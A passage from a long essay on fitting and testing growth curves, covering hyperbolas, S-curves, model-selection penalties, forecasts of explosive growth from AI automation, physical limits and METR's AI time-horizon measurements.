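This curve predicts infinitely many blades in 2018. Extended backwards, it puts the two-bladed razor in 1988, but Gillette introduced one in 1971, so the perfect fit depends on leaving out the earlier points. It predicts 20 blades for 2015, but a shaving forum thread from October of that year, Linker (2015), *The world's first 7 blade razor is here*, is about a model with seven.

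The joke works because everyone knows a razor can't have infinitely many blades. Common sense is less help in telling which curve is absurd for population or computing power, and statistics are no better a guide for choosing between them.

### Penalties for extra parameters

One remedy is to score each model on its errors and add a penalty for every adjustable parameter. For independent, normally distributed errors, a common score is the Akaike information criterion:

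n·ln(S) + 2p

where n is the number of observations, S is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of parameters. The lowest score wins. With 24 observations, as in the 1960 fit, an extra parameter has to reduce S by at least 8% to be worth including. A stricter version, the Bayesian information criterion, replaces 2p with p·ln(n) and requires a reduction of about 12%.

Such scores penalize only the parameters in the equation. An analyst who tries five series, four start dates, two transformations and three families of curves has 120 fits to choose from, and the penalty doesn't account for that search. If the errors are correlated, n also overstates the number of independent observations, and the score favors complicated models too much.

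In response to Garfinkel, Christiano objected that the alternative to the hyperbola, a series of exponentials, also has hidden parameters. Three exponentials joined end to end need six parameters (three growth rates, two break dates and a starting level), while a plain hyperbola needs three. The simple-sounding story of a farming revolution and an industrial revolution requires someone to choose when each one happened and how much growth changed.

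He adds that a flexible model needs a penalty even if we consider it just as plausible as the simple one. If each parameter can take ten distinguishable values, the hyperbola has 1,000 versions and the three exponentials have a million. If we give each family a probability of one half and spread it evenly over its versions, each version of the exponentials starts out 1,000 times less likely than each version of the hyperbola. To overcome this, the best version of the exponentials has to make the data 1,000 times as probable as the best hyperbola does.

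Christiano distrusted the breaks partly because joined curves also fit his simulations of continuous but random growth well. Another reason was that the supposed turning points in the radiocarbon data came at different times and had different explanations in each region, as one would expect if people drew the breaks after seeing the data.

Researchers who use hyperbolas also add parameters when the simple version fits poorly. Johansen and Sornette added a constant, then a wave, then a wave whose frequency changes. The log-periodic curve that Brée and colleagues tested has seven parameters, more than the three exponentials.

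A curve's simplicity isn't decisive either. Garfinkel points out that when a growth rate has recently risen, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve with an acceptable fit. He doubts that extending it usually gives good predictions, because a one-off change in the growth rate is more common. His objection to choosing models by parameter count alone is reasonable, though he offers no tally of cases to support it. A forecaster could test his claim by collecting many series that had recently accelerated and recording what each did next.

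### Testing on data the curve has not seen

Cross-validation leaves out some of the data, fits the curve to the rest and checks how well it predicts the missing part. A test of forecasting has to leave out the end of the series, which makes it a hindcast. If we left out the population for 1900 instead, both hyperbolas would predict it about equally well, because filling a gap is much easier than extending a trend.

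The result of a hindcast can depend on how far ahead it extends. Actual population in 2000 was 6.2 billion, closer to the 2027 curve's 6.8 billion than to the 2100 curve's 4.9 billion. By 2020 it was 7.9 billion, much closer to the 2100 curve's 6.7 billion than to the 2027 curve's almost 23 billion. Both curves were wrong because growth had stopped accelerating. A forecaster running the test today already knows that, and may choose a family of curves that will pass.

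Some forecasters vary the start and end of a series and treat the spread of the resulting dates as a margin of error. Brée and colleagues warn that this spread, which arises because the parameter is sloppy, may be smaller than the true uncertainty. They recommend Bayesian methods, which consider the whole range of parameter values that could have produced the data.

Simulating data from a known process can show whether a method would find a singularity if one existed. Roodman compared his method with Kremer's in this way, but the test was mild because he generated the data from his own model, and he notes that statistical theory guaranteed the result. A harder test would be to simulate steady growth with one sudden jump, fit a hyperbola to the data and count how often the fit produced a convincing but false singularity.

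The best protection against hindsight is to publish the forecast in advance, including the data, the method and the result that would count as failure. The defenders of log-periodic crash prediction admitted that their earlier papers "had not stated a precise methodology". Roodman similarly complained that no result could clearly contradict Garfinkel's hypothesis that growth was "roughly proportional" to output. Garfinkel then said that, given accurate data for 5000 BC to AD 1700 and a plausible noise term, an estimate of B significantly below 0.5 would count against hyperbolic growth.

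A forecast that gives only a singularity date is slow to test, and a wide margin of error can keep it from being refuted for decades. Forecasts of growth rates can be tested sooner. In 1960, someone who believed in the 2027 curve could have predicted population growth of 1.9% a year by 1980, and someone who believed in the 2100 curve could have predicted 1.2%. Twenty years of census data would have been enough to tell the two curves apart, even though in 1980 their singularities were still 47 and 120 years away.

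## Could the acceleration be the lower half of an S-curve?

In 1963, three years after the doomsday equation appeared, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that the rapid growth of science had to stop. In the book reissued as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, he estimated that science had grown about 100,000-fold in three centuries and argued that this growth was the early part of a logistic curve. Another hundredfold increase would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", a line reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*. He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

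Science was doubling every 10 to 15 years. According to The New York Review of Books, scientific workers already made up about 2% of the labour force, so fewer than six more doublings would turn every worker into a scientist.

In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) explained the exponential growth by the way papers build on one another. An average paper received one citation a year, and a new paper needed about 12 citations, so the literature grew by roughly 8% a year. The supply of people and money set an external limit on this growth. Price thought that the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old growth rate since about 1950. He expected the transition to saturation to last about three doubling periods, which put a "virtual breakdown" between 1980 and 1995. He added that developing countries might keep the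 world total growing at its usual pace.

Growth in the leading countries slowed, but much less than Price expected. The number of researchers in OECD countries grew 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003, a rate that doubles it in about 17 years. Price's timetable was too short even for a logistic curve, which takes three of its initial doubling periods to rise from 11% to 50% of its ceiling and more than six to rise from 10% to 90%.

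*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2015) used data up to 2012 and found that the number of cited references worldwide grew by 8% to 9% a year from the period between the world wars to 2010, with no sign of a ceiling. That rate probably overstates the growth in publications, because scientists cite recent work more than old work, and a direct count of publications since 1980 grew by only about 3% a year. Price was right that the old pace could not last everywhere, but science is still far from running out of people. Later authors have proposed other growth models, but none has won general acceptance, according to *Publication growth in science*.

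### Why a single S-curve doesn't accelerate

Price was predicting the end of exponential growth. A rise in the percentage growth rate is harder to explain with an S-curve, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic is r·(1 − y/K), which is highest at the start and falls from then on. The lower half of an S-curve looks like acceleration on an ordinary graph only because the yearly increases get larger. World population grew faster in percentage terms in 1960 than in 1900, and no single logistic in time can reproduce that rise.

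An S-curve can raise the growth rate if it starts on top of something slower. Suppose a new industry grows by 20% a year in an economy that otherwise grows by 1%. Total growth rises as the industry becomes a larger share of the economy, and falls back when the industry matures. A succession of S-curves can do the same for much longer. Their sum is

y(t) = K1/(1 + e^(−r1·(t − m1))) + K2/(1 + e^(−r2·(t − m2))) + …

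where each K is a ceiling, each r an initial growth rate and each m the year in which that curve reaches half its ceiling.

The table shows the total of three S-curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, for two versions of the third curve. The first two curves start out growing at 20% a year and reach their midpoints in years 40 and 80.

| Year | Third curve: midpoint in year 120, 20% a year | Third curve: midpoint in year 100, 40% a year |
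|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 126 | 608 |
| 120 | 610 | 1,110 |
| 140 | 1,092 | 1,110 |
| 160 | 1,110 | 1,110 |

In the first version, the total grows 12-fold between years 40 and 80 and 10-fold between years 80 and 120, which is close to exponential. In the second version, the 10-fold rise takes 20 years, so average growth doubles from about 6% to 12% a year, even though each curve's percentage growth falls throughout. If further curves kept arriving, each ten times as high as the last and after half the previous interval, the total would go to infinity in year 120.

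With only three S-curves, the total levels off at 1,110. A fourth curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint in year 110 would carry the total well past that, but by year 100 it would have added only about 3 to the total of 608. Someone looking at the total in year 100 could therefore hardly tell whether growth will level off or continue.

### Modis's logistic and its turning point

Modis argues that the acceleration in Kurzweil's charts is the first half of one very large logistic. This seems to contradict the rule about single S-curves, but Modis plots complexity against the number of the milestone, not against time. Let C be the complexity accumulated so far and n the milestone number. Then

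dC/dn = α·C·(1 − C/M)

where M is the ceiling. His assumption that all milestones have the same importance, I, means that dt/dn = I/(dC/dn). Combining the two gives growth in calendar time:

dC/dt = (α²/I)·C²·(1 − C/M)²

While C is small, this is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Modis's logistic therefore starts out like a hyperbola and can look as if it is heading to infinity until the limit on growth takes effect. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that Modis's data can be read either as half a logistic or as the approach to a singularity.

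In 2002 Modis preferred the logistic partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for an exponential in milestone number. Both levels are too high to rule out either curve. He also thought the exponential defied common sense, because it placed all future milestones within about 25 years.

Under the logistic, change was fastest around 1990, and the next milestone was due 38 years after the last. The 2002 paper gave 2038, counting from 2000. Modis later gave 2033, which is 38 years after the last milestone, in 1995. The only milestone he has since recognised, in 2023, came ten years before the logistic's 2033 date and fifteen years after the exponential's date. The logistic was closer, but Modis also decided what counted as a milestone.

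Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the analysis with 14 milestones since the control of fire and projected the next milestone for around 2050 and the one after that for between 2085 and 2092. In the new fit, the midpoint of the logistic lies three quarters of the way from the internet milestone to the AI milestone, in about 2016. The estimated midpoint moved 26 years later in the 23 years between the two papers, and both times it fell about ten years before publication.

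The turning point depends on the data used. When Modis fitted a logistic to Richard Coren's list of transitions, the midpoint fell around 1860. He called this "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990 but conceded that it had to be partly luck.

Modis offers reasons to expect a limit. Systems with too many connections become hard to adapt, and societies have brought other runaway trends under control, such as deaths from car accidents. These are reasonable grounds to think change can't accelerate forever, but they don't help to locate the peak.

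### Does another curve always follow?

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. But in his computing chart, a new paradigm has taken over each time the previous one leveled off, so he expects the envelope (the curve that runs along the successive S-curves) to keep rising. Modis also believes that S-curves follow one another, but he thinks the envelope has a ceiling too.

The Chicago biophysicist Platt (1965), in his article *The Step to Man*, applied Price's argument to technology in general. The top speed of travel had risen from 60 or 70 miles an hour with steam locomotives to 600 with jets, and rockets had reached orbit at about 17,000. One technology had repeatedly taken over from another, but Platt declared the acceleration "finished", because anything faster leaves the Earth and a shorter flight would matter little once any city was less than a day away. Sixty years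 later, airliners still fly at about 600 miles an hour.

Platt thought computers were approaching a limit too, because signals can't travel faster than light. Designers expected them to improve by another factor of 10 or 100, but not by a factor of 100,000 within 20 years. That forecast was correct, since the cost of computing fell only about 330-fold between 1965 and 1985 on Nordhaus's figures. But the total decline since 1965 passed 100,000-fold in the early 1990s, and the cost kept falling. The speed of light is a limit, but engineers kept improving computers by shrinking the parts so that signals had less far to travel.

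A long run of successful replacements is some evidence that another will come, but travel also had such a run, and it ended. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has a working candidate for the next technology, and whether the known limit applies to the goal itself or only to the current method.

Both sides can also explain away a failed forecast by redefining what is growing. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, explains that a logistic needs a "species" that multiplies and a niche of limited size. He fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue, which implied that revenue would level off, and another to its total revenue since founding, which implied that quarterly revenue would peak and decline. Modis favoured the second and thought the niche might be half full.

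Microsoft's annual revenue then rose from about $51 billion in fiscal 2007 to more than $280 billion in fiscal 2025. Modis had allowed an exception if the company changed so much that it became a different species, and cloud computing might qualify. Kurzweil's argument has a similar exception, since he can always attribute a slowdown to a delay in the next paradigm.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

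Two logistic curves can both start at 1 and at first grow by about 5% a year, even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After 46 years, they reach 9.2 and 9.9. Errors of 10% in the data would hide this difference, although one ceiling is ten times the other.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure the error in estimating an S-curve's ceiling. According to Modis's summary, the error is ±20% at 95% confidence when the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%. That precision is useful, but a forecaster must already know the ceiling to know that the data cover half the curve.

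Modis also warns that curve-fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling. To compensate, he tries several weightings of the data and keeps the one that gives the highest ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates still proved 18% too low after ten years. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. Such data contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but almost nothing about later braking. The logistic assumes that the brake strengthens steadily from the beginning, but a real process may have no brake until it reaches half its ceiling. In that case, even perfect data from the first half would be the same for every possible ceiling. Fitting a logistic would still produce a definite estimate, but it would come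 from the assumption about braking.

In one test, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average improved to 1.04. The test was generous because the method assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

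Real forecasts have missed by far more. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later authors announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. A study from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million coronavirus infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues find that such fits tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level.

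*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits three stacked logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fit accounts for 99.96% of the variation. It puts the fastest growth in 2024, one year after the data end, and implies a final total about 2.3 times the 2023 level. Jin and colleagues conclude that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

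Jin and colleagues' own comparison gives little support for that conclusion. They also tried the log-periodic curve that Johansen and Sornette used, which goes to infinity at a finite time. For the total number of systems, that curve scored 168.9 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, and the stacked logistics, which level off, scored 168.6. The logistics were clearly better only for systems from academia. Jin and colleagues also counted systems and papers, and those counts can level off while the systems themselves keep improving.

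A plateau date from a fitted S-curve is about as uncertain as a singularity date from a fitted hyperbola, because both depend on a part of the curve that the data don't cover.

### A ceiling for the 1960 equation

World population is a better case for an S-curve, because its growth rate has been falling for half a century. The blog post *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a brake to the 1960 equation, in the manner of Pierre-François Verhulst, who first proposed the logistic:

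dN/dt = α·N^(1+1/k)·[1 − (N/M)^μ]

M is the largest population the world can support, and μ controls how abruptly growth slows as N approaches M. This is the equation of von Foerster and colleagues while N is far below M, but here the population eventually levels off at M instead of becoming infinite. According to the post, several choices of the constants work about equally well.

The growth rate narrows the choice. With k = 1, close to the 1960 value, percentage growth is highest when (N/M)^μ = 1/(1 + μ). The world population's percentage growth peaked in the 1960s, when there were roughly 3.5 billion people. If μ = 1, growth peaks at half the ceiling, so the ceiling would be about 7 billion, fewer people than are alive today. Smaller values of μ raise the ceiling, but never above 2.72 times the population when growth peaked, or about 9.5 billion.

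At least with k = 1, the corrected equation therefore can't match both the date when growth peaked and the United Nations' projected maximum population of around 10.3 billion.

Modis fits an ordinary logistic to world population since 1950 and gets about 9 billion people by 2040, "approaching stabilization", with the largest yearly increase in 1997. But a logistic rises fastest at half its ceiling, and there were about 5.9 billion people in 1997, so the curve should level off near 12 billion unless it starts from a base above zero. The choice of S-curve changes the ceiling by billions, even with more than seventy years of good data and a turning point in the past.

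The UN projects births, deaths and migration separately for each country instead of fitting a curve to the total, so its projected world population can peak and then decline, which a logistic curve can't do. Demographers can also check its assumed birth rates every year, while nobody can observe M directly.

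## Could automation restart the feedback, and would it reach a singularity?

If machines can do research, the number of researchers could keep growing even after the human population stops. Higher output could then pay for more machine researchers, much as larger harvests fed more people in Kremer's population loop, and growth might accelerate again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines this possibility for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. It defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

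### The case for a restart

In Davidson's account, the feedback loop between ideas, output and people broke around 1880. If AI systems could replace people very effectively in both production and research, extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

Davidson also makes an argument that doesn't rely on ancient data. In the standard models economists built to explain steady growth, each additional machine adds less output than the one before because the number of workers to run them is limited. If machines no longer need workers, these models typically predict explosive growth. He adds that even someone who distrusts all these models should allow for another speed-up, because growth has sped up before.

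Economists in a survey that Davidson cites did not expect explosive growth by 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1% a year per person, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. However, the survey gave them only twentieth-century figures and included no questions about advanced AI or outcomes they considered unlikely. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation plausible if population growth slows and nothing makes up for the resulting shortage of researchers.

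### What machines would have to do

Suppose that machines can make everything, including more machines. Output is then

Y = A·K

where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If a share s of output goes into new machines and none wear out, the stock grows at the rate s·A. With constant technology, this is exponential growth, though it may be very fast. If technology improves by a constant percentage each year, the growth rate rises exponentially and output follows a double exponential.

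Now suppose that machines also do the research. As in the earlier models, let β measure how quickly progress gets harder, so that technology grows at the rate c·K·A^(−β), where c is a constant. Once the starting values have stopped mattering, the two equations combine to give

dA/dt = s·A²/(1 + β)

This is a hyperbola with B = 1. A larger β postpones the singularity but can't prevent it, because the stock of machines grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

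The result changes if machines do all the research but production still needs people. Labour then becomes the fixed input and, as in the earlier models, growth accelerates only if β multiplied by the fixed input's share is below 1. If labour's share is two thirds, β has to be below 1.5, but Charles Jones estimates that it is about 3 for the American economy.

| What machines do | Growth of output |
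|---|---|
| All production, with constant technology | Exponential |
| All production, with technology improving at a constant rate | Double exponential |
| All research, but production still needs people | Singularity if β × labour's share is below 1 |
| All production and all research | Singularity |

Even complete automation leaves some inputs fixed, such as land and minerals. If these still account for a tenth of income, a singularity in the last case requires β to be below 10.

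The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, find that fully automating production would robustly raise growth by a large amount, while automating research alone might not be enough.

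### AI research as a smaller loop

AI could also speed up its own development before it runs the rest of the economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this workforce builds better AI systems. Ord sets out the usual mathematics. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by A, which here means how efficiently AI uses that power. Progress rises with labour to the power λ, where a λ below 1 allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If computing power stays constant,

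dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The scale effect B is therefore λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic only if λ is larger than β. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only 1.6 times, λ is about 0.7, and β must be below 0.7 for growth to be hyperbolic. Jones's estimates of β vary widely between technologies, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly AI research gets harder.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects this loop to the rest of the economy. In its model, advances in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. A simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated. This shows how strong the combined feedback could be, but it isn't a forecast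 that software research will be fully automated.

The standard model treats AI labour as a single quantity. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this has the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency is like having more automated researchers, which doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

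### Bottlenecks

The tasks that machines can't do limit how much the others can speed up research. Suppose a project consists of tasks that have to be done one after another. If machines do a share f of the work m times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/m)

With f = 0.9, machines that are ten times as fast speed up the project about fivefold. Machines that are a thousand times as fast speed it up 9.9-fold, and no machine can speed it up more than tenfold. Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly finds that the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

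Aghion, Jones and Jones connect this to the economist William Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards activities whose productivity improves slowly. Even if machines keep taking over tasks, the remaining ones can hold overall growth steady. This is one explanation for why two centuries of automation haven't made income per person in the leading economies accelerate.

A bottleneck matters less if it keeps shrinking. In the example, halving the share of work left to people doubles the maximum speed-up, so if that share halved every year, the maximum would double every year. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as automation advances fast enough. That condition is hard to meet, though, because the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

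Computing power for experiments and data for training could also become bottlenecks, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that higher output can pay for more of both. But money can't remove every constraint. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for very large numbers. With λ = 0.5, for example, these models imply that a million times as many researchers would do a century's work in about five weeks, even if many steps depended on earlier results. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but possibly later.

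### Nordhaus's tests

If automation were about to transform the economy, some effects should appear in economic statistics. To identify them, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) divides the economy's inputs into rapidly improving information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else, which it treats as labour. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily information capital can replace labour. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth per person fades away, whereas above one, information capital comes to dominate production and growth accelerates.

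In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also soar, although labour's share of income approaches zero. Output approaches a double-exponential path, so it remains finite on every date. Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean unbounded growth rates, and in his tests he dates it to the point when growth passes 20% a year.

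Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards fast-improving goods. He notes that electronics can't replace goods such as food. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed total growth by about 0.1% a year.

He then applied six tests to production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, has newer results for three of them.

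| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
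| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results. He projected that capital's share of income would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. In his simulation, growth takes off at that level. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford researchers dropped the test of capital relative to output because it is unclear which way the ratio would move. In an economy driven by ever more productive machines, each unit of capital would eventually produce more output, so the ratio could fall. They added other indicators, including interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer and so see less reason to save. Of their twelve indicators, two show strong evidence of transformation, four show mild evidence and six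 are neutral. Output and productivity growth are among the neutral ones, and the researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The two strong results are weaker than they sound because the researchers compare recent values with the 2010 level, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Nordhaus's dates would be too late if his accelerating model is right, because he extends past trends that should then steepen. These tests could confirm an acceleration that had already reached the economy, but they would probably give little warning of one still confined to AI research.

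### Why the length of each round matters

In most of these models, each improvement immediately speeds up the next. In reality, training a new AI system can take months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of the feedback loop takes, and shows that it can matter more than how much each round achieves.

In a continuous model, dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A. Growth is super-exponential if f rises more than proportionally with A, so that f(A)/A increases without limit. If improvement comes in rounds instead, the equation becomes

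A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where n counts completed rounds. When every round takes the same time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A singularity is then impossible, however steeply f rises.

If f(A) = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. The table shows what happens if improvements instead take effect only at the end of each one-year round. It also shows a much weaker process that adds only 1 per round, but each round is half as long as the last.

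| Round | One-year rounds, each adding A² | Rounds halving in length, each adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 at year 1 | 2 at year 1 |
| 2 | 6 at year 2 | 3 at year 1.5 |
| 3 | 42 at year 3 | 4 at year 1.75 |
| 4 | 1,806 at year 4 | 5 at year 1.875 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 at year 5 | 6 at year 1.9375 |
| 20 | a number with about 213,000 digits at year 20 | 21, one minute before year 2 |

Only the weaker process has a singularity, in year 2. Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and A rises without limit. If the rounds took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total time would be infinite, so there would be no singularity even if A rose enormously in each round.

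Over a limited range, though, whether growth has a singularity may matter little. In the table, the process without a singularity passes three million in five years, while the process with one is still at 21 with one minute left before it becomes infinite. No real loop would keep halving the time each step takes for that long.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which computers do the research that keeps computing speed doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first took two years, the next would take one year and the one after six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord considers this a useful toy model but notes that each generation of chips has needed more labour and capital than the last, and that new production methods take time to introduce.

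Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. If each generation improves AI by 20%, shortening generations from six months to one month raises annual growth from 44% to about 790%. If generations can't get any shorter, A then grows exponentially at that rate until it levels off near some ceiling.

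On this account, super-exponential growth is a temporary phase between exponential growth at human speed and exponential growth at machine speed. Critics of the 1960 doomsday equation made a similar point, that the length of a pregnancy limits how fast a population can grow.

Ord's result is a good reason to doubt a singularity date from a continuous model, including the one in the six-year simulation. As he acknowledges, it is a weaker reason to doubt very rapid growth, because a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still produce a decade's worth of AI progress each year. His model is also simplified, with one loop running at a time, whereas many loops of different lengths would run at once. He suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, because nobody can tell from growth over a limited period whether a singularity lies ahead.

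### Inventions and cities

The difference between continuous growth and growth in steps also matters for models of invention. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) treats innovations as combinations of existing things. Ten elements can form 1,023 combinations, and twenty can form more than a million. If a constant fraction of the possible combinations succeeds, the solution to the continuous equation becomes infinite on a definite date, but the version with fixed time steps always stays finite.

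Bellina and colleagues apply the model to Modis's milestones. The continuous version predicts a singularity in 2058, give or take 18 years. The step-by-step version predicts milestones in 2045 and 2065. Because the second falls after 2058, the researchers conclude that the idea of a singularity doesn't apply to this version.

But the steps in their forecast get shorter. Each step lasts until the next milestone, and their formula makes each gap about a third shorter than the one before. Continuing the calculation packs infinitely many milestones into the time before about 2103, so by Ord's test this version has a singularity too. (All these dates may be 20 years too late, since Bellina and colleagues put Modis's 1995 milestone in 2015.)

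Combining old ideas doesn't always produce acceleration. The US patent office classifies inventions by technology codes, and the number of patents has risen exponentially with the number of codes. But the number of codes rose only linearly until about 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time, with no singularity.

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues reported that wages, output and patents rise more than proportionally with a city's population, typically with an exponent between 1.1 and 1.3. If a city uses these gains to grow, its population in their growth equation becomes infinite in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. Since resources are limited, the city would stagnate or collapse before then, unless a major innovation changed the conditions and started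 a new cycle of growth.

Each cycle leaves less time for the next innovation, so innovations have to arrive faster and faster to keep growth going. With an exponent of 1.15, and ignoring the cost of maintaining the existing city, a city ten times as large would reach its singularity in about 71% of the time. If innovations take some minimum time to develop and spread, they will eventually come too late and growth will have to slow.

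### Physical limits

Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that even ordinary growth can't last long by historical standards. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Karnofsky estimates that the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Nobody could reach resources beyond the galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light. Steady growth therefore has to end in less time than has passed since farming began, but the calculation doesn't show whether growth will first speed up, slow down or collapse.

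Energy could impose a limit much sooner. The world now uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and about 9,000 times as much sunlight reaches the Earth. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would equal all that sunlight in about 35 years and the Sun's entire output in about 117. Growth beyond the solar system would be delayed by the time needed to travel between stars.

Output can grow faster than energy use. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillionfold since the ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, and argues that smaller and more efficient machines could overcome some physical limits. Efficiency gains are themselves limited, because every process needs some minimum amount of energy.

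Physical limits rule out an infinite economy but still allow a very large increase in output. Even with no gain in energy efficiency, a thousandfold increase would need about a ninth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Output would take about 350 years to grow that much at 2% a year, and about 26 years at 30%.

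## Is AI progress itself faster than exponential?

If AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, the effect should appear in tests of those systems well before it appears in national output. The best-known test comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. The model itself usually works several times faster.

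### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success, p, falls with the task's human time, t:

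p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how sharply success falls off, and h is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

GPT-4 (2023) had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 (August 2025) had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

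Growth since 2019 has been roughly exponential, but the doubling time depends on the years measured. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found faster growth in 2025 than in 2024. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months from METR's newer task set. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

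| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
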